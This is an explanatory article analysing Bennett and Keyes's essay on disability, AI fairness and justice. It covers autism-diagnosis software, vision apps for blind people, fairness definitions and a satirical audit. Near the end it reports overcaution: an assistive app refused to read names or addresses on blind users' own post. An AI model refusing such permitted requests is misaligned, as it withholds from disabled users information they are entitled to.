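# "What Is the Point of Fairness?": Cynthia L. Bennett and Os Keyes on disability, AI and justice

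## The essay and its argument

*What Is the Point of Fairness?* is a short 2019 essay by Cynthia L. Bennett and Os Keyes on disability and artificial intelligence (AI). By then, researchers had spent several years measuring whether AI systems treat people differently by race or gender, and a few had begun to ask the same about disability. Bennett and Keyes welcomed the attention but thought the question too narrow. They argued that a system can treat disabled people exactly as it treats everyone else and still strengthen the institutions that hold power over them. They wanted work on AI ethics to address justice instead: who holds power, how to repair past harm, and whether anyone should deploy the system at all. Bennett and Keyes examined two cases, software that diagnoses autism and computer vision (AI that extracts information from images and video) for blind people.

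Bennett and Keyes were both doctoral researchers in Human Centered Design & Engineering at the University of Washington. Bennett studied design methods from the standpoint of disability studies; Keyes studied gender, infrastructure and power. They posted the essay on the preprint server arXiv in August 2019 and gave it as a short talk at a workshop in Pittsburgh on 27 October. IBM sponsored the workshop, and several other speakers worked at Microsoft, IBM or Google, according to the programme for the *ACM ASSETS 2019 Workshop on AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* from SIGACCESS, the accessible-computing group of the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists. SIGACCESS also published the essay in issue 125 of its newsletter, with seven other position papers from the workshop. The issue is dated October 2019 in the SIGACCESS Newsletter (2019), but March 2020, when it reached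 the ACM's digital library, in the bibliography dblp's record of *ACM SIGACCESS Accessibility and Computing, Volume 125* (2020).

### Two models of disability

The argument relies on a distinction between the medical and social models of disability. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), which Bennett co-authored, set out this distinction a month after the workshop. On the medical model, disability is an impairment or disorder in the individual, which medicine identifies by comparison with a "normal" body. If a wheelchair user can't get up a staircase, the problem is in their legs. On the social model, the problem is the stairs, because disability is produced by environments and attitudes that exclude people. Bennett and Keyes name only the medical model, but their phrase "systems of oppression that give rise to disability" plainly draws on the social one.

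Whittaker and colleagues also report doubts about separating the two models so cleanly. The models are hard to tell apart in practice, and a strict social model can play down problems like chronic pain, which changes to a person's surroundings don't remove. Still, the social model makes it harder to test software for bias. Such tests usually sort people by a single variable and check that the system works equally well for each group. If disability depends on a person's surroundings, the same person may count as disabled in one setting and not in another, so the tester has no stable variable to sort by.

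### Fairness as the essay defines it

Bennett and Keyes take their definition of fairness from Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, and from the information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019). On this definition, a system is fair if cases that differ only in disability get the same outcome. The essay contains no mathematics, but the definition can be written as a formula. If f is the system's output, d is whether the person is disabled (1) or not (0), and x is everything else relevant about the case, fairness requires that f(x, 1) = f(x, 0) for every x.

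The essay's test of fairness is one of many. Another, called group fairness or statistical parity, requires a system to select members of a protected group at about the same rate as everyone else. Suppose a lender's software scores people on income alone. It passes the essay's test because disability never enters the score, but if disabled applicants earn less on average, it approves them at a lower rate and fails group fairness. Hoffmann distinguishes between such definitions and lists a further one that compares error rates between groups. Bennett and Keyes mostly treat the definitions as one, which makes the field they criticize look more uniform than it was.

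Bennett and Keyes mainly object to the assumption, behind the usual remedies, that unfairness is "a failure of implementation". On this view, an unfair system was built badly and can be fixed, typically with more representative data or better handling of outliers (people whose data differ so much from the typical case that a model learns little about them). People who reason this way don't have to ask whether the system should exist.

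### Two claims of different strength

Bennett and Keyes draw two conclusions, which need different evidence. The weaker one, the insufficiency claim, is that fairness alone misses important harms to disabled people. They write that applying fairness to their two cases, "while an improvement over inaction, does not prevent the harms" that the technology makes possible. The stronger one, the danger claim, appears in the essay's conclusion, where they call fairness "highly dangerous for conversations around disability and AI to centre".

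A single serious harm that survives a perfect fairness score is enough to show that fairness is insufficient. To show that it is dangerous, the essay must establish that putting fairness at the centre leaves disabled people worse off than a different conversation would have. It suggests that a fairer diagnostic tool might entrench the doctors who act as gatekeepers, and that a fairer assistive tool might serve otherwise privileged disabled people while harming those who are multiply marginalised, meaning disadvantaged in several interacting ways, for example as disabled, Black and poor. The abstract says only that looking "solely" through fairness "risks" such results, but the conclusion drops both hedges. It is also odd for the same essay to call fairness both an improvement over inaction and highly dangerous. The two claims are consistent only if the repairs themselves do some good and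 the danger lies in what a fairness-centred discussion crowds out or makes respectable.

### A fair machine for killing people

A few months before the essay, Keyes co-wrote a satire that illustrates the claim that fairness is insufficient. In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pose as auditors for a company that turns old people into food. Its software finds people with few social ties, a computer vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The auditors apply fairness, accountability and transparency, the three standards then current in the field.

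To check fairness, the engineers test the system on 900 images. It selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but no more than 3.4% of any group of transgender or non-binary people. The engineers respond in the standard way, by adding photographs and social data from 3,000 more people, mostly from the neglected groups. Every group's rate then falls between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the gap narrows only because the system selects more people from the other groups to be killed. For accountability, the drone gives each victim ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. If they win, they are offered a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, victims receive a list of the variables behind their scores, including birthday cards.

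Near the end, Bennett and Keyes imagine a critic complaining that the work "assumes algorithmic failures to be a question of implementation", which is almost the phrase they would use themselves. They cite the essay's satire as a challenge to the idea that fairness can produce justice by itself.

The mulching satire shows conclusively that passing a fairness test doesn't make a system acceptable. The argument is harder to apply to real assistive technology, because plenty of blind people want an app that reads labels aloud, while nobody defends the purpose of the mulching machine. The satire also illustrates the danger of a company using an audit to look respectable, but it isn't evidence that this happens. That would require showing real companies doing it and real people suffering as a result.

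Keyes has since returned to the joke in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), which Hutson also co-wrote. The paper uses it to satirize pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the differing values of many communities. The new machine kills each group, disabled people included, at the rate the local community prefers. In a serious note, the authors say they don't regard all alignment work as evil. They repeat only the insufficiency claim, that if treating values as a technical problem lets harmful systems through, "perhaps this framing is not enough".

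### Four limits, or three

Bennett and Keyes rely on Hoffmann, whom they also thank for feedback, for the reasons why fairness falls short. They credit her with four "primary limitations", but she names three in her paper, all drawn from criticism of American antidiscrimination law.

The first limit is a focus on bad actors. Courts looked for a blameworthy individual and a narrow chain of cause and effect, and did not address wider conditions. In her view, work on algorithms has often just replaced the bad actor with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". The second is single-axis thinking centred on disadvantage. She draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that Black women lost employment cases because courts compared them with Black men on race and with white women on gender, and so missed discrimination specific to Black women. The third is too much focus on a narrow set of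 goods: rights, opportunities and resources. Distributing these evenly does little for a wheelchair user if the buildings where people exercise them have no ramps.

The essay's list lines up with hers only in part:

| Limit in Bennett and Keyes | Nearest point in Hoffmann | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness tries to raise the disadvantaged without saying how the privileges of the powerful will change | Centring disadvantage hides the production of advantage | Closely; this is half of her second limit |
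| Fairness needs well-defined traits, so that a system knows what to do with them | Fairness work treats social categories as given | Loosely; she makes the point in passing |
| Fairness handles one identity at a time, though many people are multiply marginalised | Single-axis thinking | Closely; this is the other half of her second limit |
| Fairness ties marginalisation to particular things, such as employment, when the same standards follow people everywhere | A narrow set of goods | Fairly closely |
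| (not on the list) | A focus on bad actors | Absent here, though the attack on "failure of implementation" is similar |

The point about well-defined traits matters most for disability, though it is the loosest match to Hoffmann's three points and isn't one of them. Relying on such traits is a much bigger problem when a condition can come and go within a day, or when people have good reason not to disclose it. Bennett and Keyes were right to treat it separately.

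Hoffmann's tone is different too. She writes that the limits she describes are not "absolute or impossible to overcome" and that she offers no "fatal diagnosis". She allows that rights, opportunities and resources may belong in future solutions. In one of her best examples, software wrongly flags rich and poor people equally often, but the rich person has more time and money to contest the mistake. This strongly supports the claim that fairness is insufficient. She gives less support for the claim that it is dangerous, mainly a warning that relying uncritically on antidiscrimination thinking could undermine deeper change.

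### Equality, justice and what the essay leaves open

The title adapts that of "What Is the Point of Equality?", a 1999 article by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Richard Arneson (1999) summarised the article as an attack on "luck egalitarianism", the view that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. A luck egalitarian would treat a disability as a misfortune and compensate the person for it. According to Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Anderson worried that giving people special treatment because of their inferiority expresses contempt for them. She proposed "democratic equality" instead. In a reply to critics on BEARS, an online review service at Brown University, she explained that democratic equality secures specific freedoms, such as moving about and appearing in public without shame.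 On this view, a wheelchair matters because it gives its user the freedom to move about.

Bennett and Keyes turn from comparing outcomes to examining who has power over whom, much as Anderson turned from compensating for bad luck to examining how people relate to one another. But they cite her only for the remark that equality is a contested idea, and do not use her account of what equality requires.

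Bennett and Keyes give a thin account of justice. They write that it guides efforts to repair past harm and may support AI that is equitable in how people handle data and in whether they deploy a system or withhold it. They urge researchers to examine the social structures their work upholds, to learn from disability studies, and to centre multiply marginalised disabled people. But the essay gives no test for telling a just system from an unjust one, and doesn't say who should decide or how to weigh a real benefit to one disabled person against a risk to another. A developer who accepted the whole argument would know which questions to ask but still not know when to stop building. Some of these omissions are reasonable in a short workshop paper, but they mean that the essay compares fairness, a precise but narrow standard, with justice, a broad one it never spells out.

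### Widen fairness, or drop it?

Bennett and Keyes were among many critics of AI who shifted from asking how to correct biased systems to asking which systems anyone should build. Green was part of this shift too, and had argued in 2018 for framing the debate in terms of justice. In his 2022 paper, he responds to their line of criticism, though he doesn't cite them. Their definition of fairness matches what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which means treating like cases alike and looking only at the moment of decision. He thinks this is badly inadequate and that the solution is a broader idea of fairness.

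His main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest within two years, the software had labelled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. The vendor's defenders answered that a high-risk label implied the same probability of reoffending for both races. Computer scientists soon showed that no system can meet both standards unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Green argues that even if the software predicted perfectly, and so met both standards, courts using it would jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones, because past and present discrimination has produced conditions in which Black defendants reoffend more often.

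Under his alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, reformers first ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, they should reduce the disparity before the decision, through housing or education, say, and reduce the harm that follows it, for example by offering support where courts now impose detention. They consider whether an algorithm would help only after that, and often it won't. If neither problem is present, the ordinary formal tests are appropriate.

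So Green accepts the insufficiency claim for formal fairness. He also accepts part of the danger claim, since he thinks risk scores that look fair help to legitimise jailing people before trial. He disagrees with Bennett and Keyes about whether to abandon the word "fairness", but the dispute is partly verbal, because his substantive fairness covers most of what they call justice, including the option of not using an algorithm. His version has the advantage of offering a procedure, though he admits that it depends on people agreeing about which hierarchies are unjust. He works the procedure out for race and mentions ability only in a list of other hierarchies to consider.

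The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan helped build the field and co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, an experience he calls an exercise in disillusionment. In his later *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (manuscript dated 26 August 2025, volume dated 2026), he argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation that runs it and the people subject to it, so looking for it in an algorithm's statistics is a mistake about what kind of thing it is. Even if COMPAS showed no racial disparity, he says, jailing people for crimes they might commit would still need defending. He credits the fairness movement with forcing some companies and governments to fix discriminatory tools, but judges it only minimally effective at preventing harm overall.

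Narayanan doesn't discuss disability, but he weighs almost the same two claims as the essay. He is confident that fairness is too narrow, and less sure whether the push for it is merely ineffectual or "makes things worse", because the idea that small improvements prevent deeper reform is hard to test. His evidence of harm comes from hiring software, whose vendors won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products could predict who would do the job well.

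## Software that diagnoses autism

The first case is software that analyzes video of a child and estimates whether the child is autistic. Bennett and Keyes cite prototypes from the 2010s whose developers hoped to shorten the wait for a diagnosis. The developers studied children whom doctors had already diagnosed, looking for signs of autism in their facial expressions, displays of emotion and repetitive movements.

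Geraldine Dawson and Guillermo Sapiro, two developers of a 2014 prototype, later worked on SenseToKnow, a tablet app for detecting autism. Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues tested it on 475 toddlers during routine check-ups (*Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, 2023). The toddler sits on a parent's lap and watches short films on an iPad, some with people on one side of the screen and objects on the other. During the films, an examiner standing behind calls the child's name three times. The child then plays a bubble-popping game. The session takes about ten minutes.

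The software finds the child's face in every frame from the tablet's camera, marks 49 points on it and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. It turns this into 19 measurements, such as how long the child looks at people, how varied the movements of the eyebrows and mouth are, and how quickly the child turns when called. The game adds four more. A set of 1,000 models, each made of decision trees (chains of if-then rules), learns which combinations of measurements distinguish autistic children from others, and the average of the models' outputs is a score between 0 and 1. The app doesn't measure repetitive behaviour, which a formal diagnosis requires.

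### Learning from past diagnoses

Bennett and Keyes first consider whether such software is fair. Rates of autism diagnosis differ between boys and girls, and research has found further biases by ethnicity, class and place. A model trained on past diagnoses may therefore learn what autism looks like in white boys. A girl's family could then receive an apparently objective result that she isn't autistic and doesn't qualify for support.

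Later figures suggest the gaps are still large. Perochon and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 American children in which the standard parent questionnaire picked up only 39% of those who were autistic. Its positive results were also less reliable for girls and children of colour. Megerian, Dey and colleagues write in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (2022) that about 27% of autistic children in the US have no diagnosis at age eight. They say diagnosis usually comes three years after a parent's first concern, and later for children who are female, non-white, poor or rural.

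The usual remedy, a more diverse dataset, helps if the training data include too few girls, but not if doctors have mislabelled the girls who are included. In the SenseToKnow study, psychologists examined only children whose questionnaire, parents or doctor had raised a concern. The others counted as "neurotypical" unless a relevant diagnosis appeared in their health records by age four. An autistic girl whom everyone had overlooked would therefore enter the data as neurotypical, and if the app flagged her, the researchers would count that as an error by the app. Perochon and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. The problem supports the insufficiency claim only weakly, because examining every child would fix much of it without any change in who holds power.

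### How accurate are the newer tools?

Since 2019 autism software has moved from prototypes into clinics. The best-known product is Canvas Dx, from the Californian company Cognoa. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2021, according to the review *Digital Mental Health* (2026), and cleared it again in April 2025 (FDA, 2025). Canvas Dx differs from the prototypes in that trained people watch the two home videos parents upload and answer about 30 questions on what they see. A parent and a doctor also fill in questionnaires, and the AI analyses only the answers. It returns a positive result, a negative one or no result at all.

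EarliPoint is closer to what Bennett and Keyes had in mind. It tracks a toddler's eyes during about twelve minutes of filmed social scenes and compares where the child looks, moment by moment, with where non-autistic children look. Its developers, Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*, built it on one group of children and tested it on another. A third approach, from Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, combines questionnaires, a parent interview and an observation by video call. All these studies judged the software against diagnoses by specialists or in health records:

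| Tool | Study | Children tested | Autistic children it identified | Other children it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow | Perochon and colleagues | 377 (49 autistic, the rest neurotypical) | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Canvas Dx | Megerian and colleagues | 425 (122 autistic) | 98.4% of those given a definite result | 78.9% of those given a definite result |
| EarliPoint | Jones and colleagues, second group | 370 (186 autistic) | 80.6% | 82.3% |
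| Combined algorithm | Kaat and colleagues, validation group | 213 (172 autistic) | 90% | 84% |

The figures for Canvas Dx make it look better than it is, because it gave a definite result for only 135 of the 425 children. It identified 63 of the 122 autistic children, or 52%, when those without a definite result are included. EarliPoint did worse in a later trial of 475 children, identifying 71.0% of the autistic ones, according to *Digital Mental Health*. Wang, Luo and Wen (2026) pooled 26 studies in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* and found that AI identified about 91% of autistic people and correctly ruled out autism in about 87% of others. Both figures fell by a few points when they removed studies with overlapping data. Two of the 26 studies included fewer than 20 people who weren't autistic, which is very few for measuring false alarms. Wang and colleagues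 recommend using AI to help with diagnosis but not to replace it.

### Accuracy by race and sex

SenseToKnow's results by race are less even than the paper's abstract suggests. The app wrongly flagged 13 of 28 neurotypical Black children (46%) but 44 of 255 white ones (17%). The Black group is small, but the gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. The abstract mentions only that the app found autistic children about equally often in every group, and suggests that such tools could help reduce disparities. This gives the danger claim a little support, since a favourable fairness result made the app look better than it was. But another fairness measure in the same paper revealed the problem.

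In a trial of Canvas Dx, the software's positive results were right for 51 of 58 boys but only 12 of 20 girls. Megerian and colleagues report no difference because the margins of error overlap, but they also say that the trial was too small to compare groups properly. Part of the gap arises because autism was more common among the boys. Among children with a definite result, 57% of the boys and 29% of the girls were autistic. Even if the software wrongly flagged non-autistic boys and girls equally often, a larger share of its positive results would be wrong for girls. The same conflict between two standards of fairness, equal false positive rates and equally reliable positive results, arose over COMPAS. More reassuringly, a 2025 study of the software in ordinary use, covering 254 children, found no significant difference by sex, according to *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* (2026).

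Kaat and colleagues ran formal fairness tests on their algorithm, and it failed several. False positives were more common among boys, white children and children without cognitive delays, which they took to mean that the algorithm may underdiagnose girls, non-white children and children with cognitive delays. But false positives were so rare (none among girls, one among Black children) that a single child could shift the scores. Two older instruments that feed into the algorithm failed similar tests, so Kaat and colleagues conclude that the algorithm carried existing bias forward. This isn't fully convincing, because the older instruments tended to diagnose too many children, while the algorithm tended to diagnose too few.

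Kaat and colleagues treat a shortage of positive results as a disadvantage, because a diagnosis brings help. By that reasoning, SenseToKnow's extra false alarms might even favour Black children, by getting more of them examined. But if a mistaken label does harm, the same false alarms discriminate against them. No fairness formula can settle which reading is right, because that depends on what a diagnosis does to a child's life. Bennett and Keyes want researchers to ask about that effect, and the need to ask is the best support in this case for the insufficiency claim.

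### What equal accuracy would leave

Even if developers solved these problems and the software worked equally well for everyone, Bennett and Keyes would still object, mainly on grounds of power. They draw on research into medicalisation, the process by which a human difference comes under the authority of medicine. Doctors already decide who counts as autistic. Software adds technical authority to their medical authority, so the patient's own account carries even less weight. Treating all patients alike doesn't solve this, because they are all still subject to that authority.

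They add that the diagnostic systems that developers use as a baseline have little validity. That is too strong, but the baseline is certainly less reliable than a percentage score implies. In the Canvas Dx trial, a second specialist agreed with the first only 79% of the time, and in a third of the software's 15 "false positives" one specialist had judged the child autistic. Kaat and colleagues found that rituals and insistence on sameness made an autism diagnosis *less* likely in their data, which contradicts the official criteria, so they dropped the item. That was reasonable because their sample was unusual. All the children were already receiving help, and 80% were autistic. But dropping the item meant that the algorithm couldn't be used to challenge the official definition on this point.

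In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge four real cases each, two of them with help from an AI system that underlines signs of autism in a child's written records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians still got the answer right 67% of the time, while trainees never did. These percentages are rough because only about ten judgements involved a wrong suggestion, but the worry that people will defer to the software's technical authority looks justified for inexperienced staff. Bennett and Keyes describe a slightly different form of this worry, in which software reinforces doctors' judgement, whereas here it displaced the judgement of junior doctors.

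Their second argument is that the software makes formal diagnosis seem the only legitimate way to be autistic. This argument is strong for adults who identify as autistic without a doctor's confirmation, but much weaker for the children these tools assess, who are under six and too young to identify themselves that way. For a toddler, it matters more whether the family can get help without a diagnosis, which is possible to some extent in Illinois. The 639 children whom Kaat and colleagues studied were already in the state's early-intervention programme, most often because of delays in speech or general development, and had joined on average about seven months before the study assessed them for autism. Identifying autism gives children access to more specialised services. Offering those services according to need would weaken the gatekeepers more than any improvement to the software would.

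### Is an earlier diagnosis better?

Developers mostly defend these tools by pointing to waiting lists. In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) followed 80 children whom seven primary care doctors assessed with Canvas Dx. The doctors still made the diagnostic decisions. The average time from enrolment to diagnosis was 39 days, while specialist centres in Missouri reported typical waits of 180 to 264 days. Families also travelled about 45 miles less to an appointment. About two-thirds of the households earned under $50,000 a year, so these benefits reached lower-income families.

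The software probably deserves only part of the credit. Cognoa sponsored the study, the doctors had already trained to diagnose autism without Canvas Dx, and only three of the seven agreed that it saved them time overall. The software's definite results matched the doctors' diagnoses in all 42 cases, but the doctors saw those results before deciding, so they could have matched partly because the doctors deferred to the software.

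*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports a trial of Canvas Dx on 28 children at a children's hospital in Washington, DC, where the wait for an autism evaluation was over a year. The software gave a definite result for 22 of the children, and specialists agreed with 20 of those results. Every child still had an evaluation of about an hour with a specialist, so the trial shows that the software can fit into a busy clinic but not that it shortens the wait.

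Bennett and Keyes doubt that earlier diagnosis is better and say it may do harm, citing one book chapter. There is more evidence for the opposing view. Megerian and colleagues cite studies that link early treatment to gains in communication, thinking and everyday skills, and Sohl and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial as evidence that treatment is less effective when it starts at 27 months instead of 18. Many families would want their child's speech to improve as early as possible.

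Much of the disagreement is about the treatment itself. Resnik and colleagues want early diagnosis so that children can receive "intensive behavioral intervention", while Bennett and Keyes count many behaviour-change therapies among the harms that follow from the label. Proof that a therapy works better at 18 months won't persuade someone who objects to its aim. The evaluations of the tools don't settle the disagreement either, since they measure accuracy, speed and satisfaction, not how the children fare years later. On current evidence, faster diagnosis probably helps families who want support and can't get it otherwise, but whether the treatment that follows is good for the child depends on which treatment it is.

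### From "autism = death" to the software

Bennett and Keyes start from the scholar Mitzi Waltz's phrase "autism = death". They argue that people associate autism with cost, incapability and risk, and that these associations have led to harmful therapies and to parents murdering autistic children in so-called mercy killings. Their most extreme claim is that software that diagnoses autism "might well be considered death too" if its designers ignore this context.

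The killings are a terrible reason to take stigma seriously, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Bennett and Keyes offer no evidence that children with the label are in more danger than similar children without it, or that the software adds to the danger. A child without a diagnosis still behaves in ways that others notice and judge, and the family may get less help. The argument would also apply to a diagnosis by a kind and careful doctor, so it isn't specific to computer vision. Waltz's subtitle refers to "a catastrophic medical model" of autism, which suggests that she was criticizing a way of portraying autistic people. Some developers now portray them differently. Jones and colleagues call disability "a cocreation" of a person's vulnerabilities and surroundings, which is close to the social model, although EarliPoint still scores children by how far their gaze departs from the norm.

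A more modest version of the argument still holds. Developers worry much more about missing an autistic child than about wrongly labelling a child who isn't. Megerian and colleagues say they designed Canvas Dx to minimise missed diagnoses, and they play down its 15 false positives on the grounds that all those children had some other developmental condition and might benefit from similar treatment. If the label carries even part of the stigma that Bennett and Keyes describe, a false positive does more harm than Megerian and colleagues suggest. But developers could respond without abandoning the software, by setting a stricter threshold or following up the children they mislabel.

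### Refusing to build

Rua M. Williams, then at the University of Florida, went further in a poster abstract for the same workshop, ACM ASSETS's *Workshop on AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2019). Williams wrote that ethics frameworks keep failing and gaining new parts, and that perhaps some systems are "inherently violent, even if they are fair". Williams argued that researchers should learn to refuse to build such systems. The principle is sound, as the mulching machine shows, but the abstract doesn't explain how to recognise an inherently violent system. Software that helps a worried family get an answer from a doctor doesn't seem to be one, and refusing to build it would harm families already on waiting lists.

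The case for refusal is stronger when software screens children about whom nobody has raised a concern. Perochon and colleagues propose SenseToKnow for routine screening of all toddlers, of whom they assume about 2% are autistic. They estimate that, at that rate, only about 9% of the children the app flagged would be autistic, and only about 4% of the Black children it flagged. Combining the app with the parent questionnaire raises the overall figure to about 20%. These figures are a reason to restrict how clinics use the app until it works better for Black children, but not to ban it, because a positive result leads to an examination rather than straight to a diagnosis.

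## Computer vision for blind people

In the essay's second case, the disabled person holds the camera rather than sitting in front of it, as the autistic child does in the first. Bennett and Keyes cite research prototypes that recognise objects and scenes, identify the person a blind user is talking to, or convert that person's facial expressions into signals the user can feel. They also cite Seeing AI, a Microsoft phone app that describes aloud what the camera is pointing at.

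Blind people can now choose from several such apps. *VisionAssist* (2026), which presents an open-source one, lists others. Seeing AI, Google Lookout and Envision AI describe scenes and read text, and Aira and Be My Eyes can also connect the user to a sighted person. The biggest change since 2019 is that users can ask questions about a photo, because many apps now run on language models that take in images. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app of this kind and had them keep a diary for two weeks. Its descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the team's earlier study of older captioning software. The app did worse on follow-up questions. It got 22.2% of the answers wrong, and some mistakes were hard to notice, such as the wrong dose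 of a medicine. It ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so current apps probably do better.

### Which homes the software recognises

Bennett and Keyes again start with fairness, asking whose surroundings the software can recognise. Their evidence comes from *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, a study by four Facebook researchers (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each family's monthly income. They dropped abstract categories like "most loved item", which left 117 kinds of object. In February 2019 they ran the photos through five commercial services (from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and one model trained on public data. Human judges counted a photo as correctly recognised if any of a system's top five guesses matched its label.

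All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income under $50 than for those with over $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Microsoft's service labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. DeVries and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training photos come disproportionately from rich countries and the people who collected them used English search terms.

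Better models haven't closed the gap. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict how well image-recognition models will perform on unfamiliar photos. On 1,600 images from Dollar Street, the models it ranked highest gained more accuracy on photos from richer homes than on photos from poorer ones. Part of the gap may come from the labels, though they don't explain errors like mistaking soap for cheese. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" because people sleep on it. A system that correctly answered "straw mat" might be marked wrong.

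This evidence is indirect, because professional photographers took the pictures. Blind people's own photos are more often blurred or dark, which makes the task harder. Still, a blind person in a poor household probably gets worse service than one in a rich household, and that matters a lot if the app is their main way of reading a label.

The income gap does little to support either of the essay's two claims, because a fairness test found it and better training data could fix much of it. But it shows how narrow the essay's definition of fairness is. That definition compares cases that differ only in disability, and here both users are blind. The software has no information about who took the photo, so it would pass the essay's test while failing a comparison by income.

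### Three objections and a reply

Bennett and Keyes also argue that the software would do harm even if it worked equally well for everyone, because it moves judgement from the user to a commercial product, reinforces the idea that sight is the superior sense, and gives surveillance a sympathetic justification.

Another paper from the same workshop contains a reply to all three, though it wasn't written as one. In *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities*, Findlater, Goodman and colleagues (2019) point out that these tools give disabled people information that everyone else already has. A sighted person who walks into a room, for example, sees who is there. Asking for the same information is a demand for fairness in almost exactly the essay's sense, since two people who differ only in disability should end up knowing the same things. Anyone who objects to the tools has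 to explain why blind people should continue to have less information than sighted people.

### Who does the judging

People who use a white cane interpret what it detects for themselves. Bennett and Keyes worry that computer vision gives them a conclusion instead, and that people defer to technology even when other information contradicts it. They cite *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), in which the researchers watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures. Microsoft's software had written the captions, and four of them were completely wrong. The researchers warned the participants that this could happen.

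The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to prove wrong anyone who thought the best days were over. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick. One woman reasoned that the man might be older, which would fit the message, and said she would probably have retweeted the post. She also said she only half trusted such captions and normally checked pictures with her daughter.

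MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some read captions like "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others read "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". The second wording slightly reduced trust in captions that didn't fit the tweet (the average was 1.8 instead of 2.0 on a three-point scale) without reducing trust in captions that did. The extra doubt was justified, because all the captions that didn't fit were at least partly wrong.

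The study strongly supports the claim that blind users trusted captions too much. It gives less support to Bennett and Keyes's explanation that people think too highly of technology. One participant said she had to trust the captions because she had nothing else to go on, which is a different reason. Rewording the captions also helped a little, although Bennett and Keyes consider that kind of technical repair inadequate.

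Newer apps reduce the problem but make it harder to spot. The participants in the diary study rated their app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, although more than a fifth of its follow-up answers were wrong. An error such as a wrong dose sounds much more plausible than a skateboarder in a Clinton tweet. Findlater and colleagues add that developers often explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the part of the picture it relied on, which doesn't help a blind person check the decision.

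Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also found that the app sometimes refused to read out names or addresses on people's letters, yet it read other users' salary details aloud. Sighted people can read their own post without a company's software withholding parts of it. Here the demand for equal access supports Bennett and Keyes's concern with power.

But a white cane can't do most of what these apps do, such as reading a pill bottle, so the apps should be compared with asking someone for help. The woman who checked pictures with her daughter said the daughter was getting tired of it. Still, human help can be better. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) describes a blind woman who couldn't find a stain on her blanket with ChatGPT's camera and voice mode, then found it with a volunteer on Be My Eyes. One case proves little, but it is a reason to keep human services going alongside the software.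 An app takes judgement away from blind people mainly when it becomes their only option.

### Sight above the other senses

Bennett and Keyes acknowledge that accessibility researchers praise what blind people learn through touch and hearing, but they would find the praise more convincing if researchers put the same effort into tools that train those senses. This complaint about priorities is reasonable, though they give no figures on how researchers divide their effort. It isn't an argument against any particular app, because someone can be expert at finding their way by sound and still want to know what is in a photo of their niece.

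The argument is stronger when applied to the photo itself. On the social model of disability, an undescribed photo is like a staircase with no ramp, and whoever posts it could add the ramp by describing it. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, report that only 0.1% of images on Twitter appeared to have descriptions in 2019. They interviewed 25 people who use screen readers (software that reads the screen aloud), and all 25 said that a description written by a person was most likely to make them engage with a picture. If automatic captions make people feel they needn't write their own, blind users could lose out, but *What Is the Point of Fairness?* doesn't show that this happens. Since most pictures had no description, even a poor automatic caption usually doesn't replace one written by a person.

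### A sympathetic reason for surveillance

The third objection concerns the people in front of the camera. Bennett and Keyes ask how anyone could keep technology built for a blind person out of policing, and they predict that critics of such technology may be shamed for opposing something that helps disabled people. The scholar Mara Mills calls the tactic they fear "assistive pretext", which means using disabled people's needs as the first justification for a technology meant for a wider market. The benefit to disabled people can be real, but it becomes a pretext when a company uses it to win acceptance for everything else the technology does.

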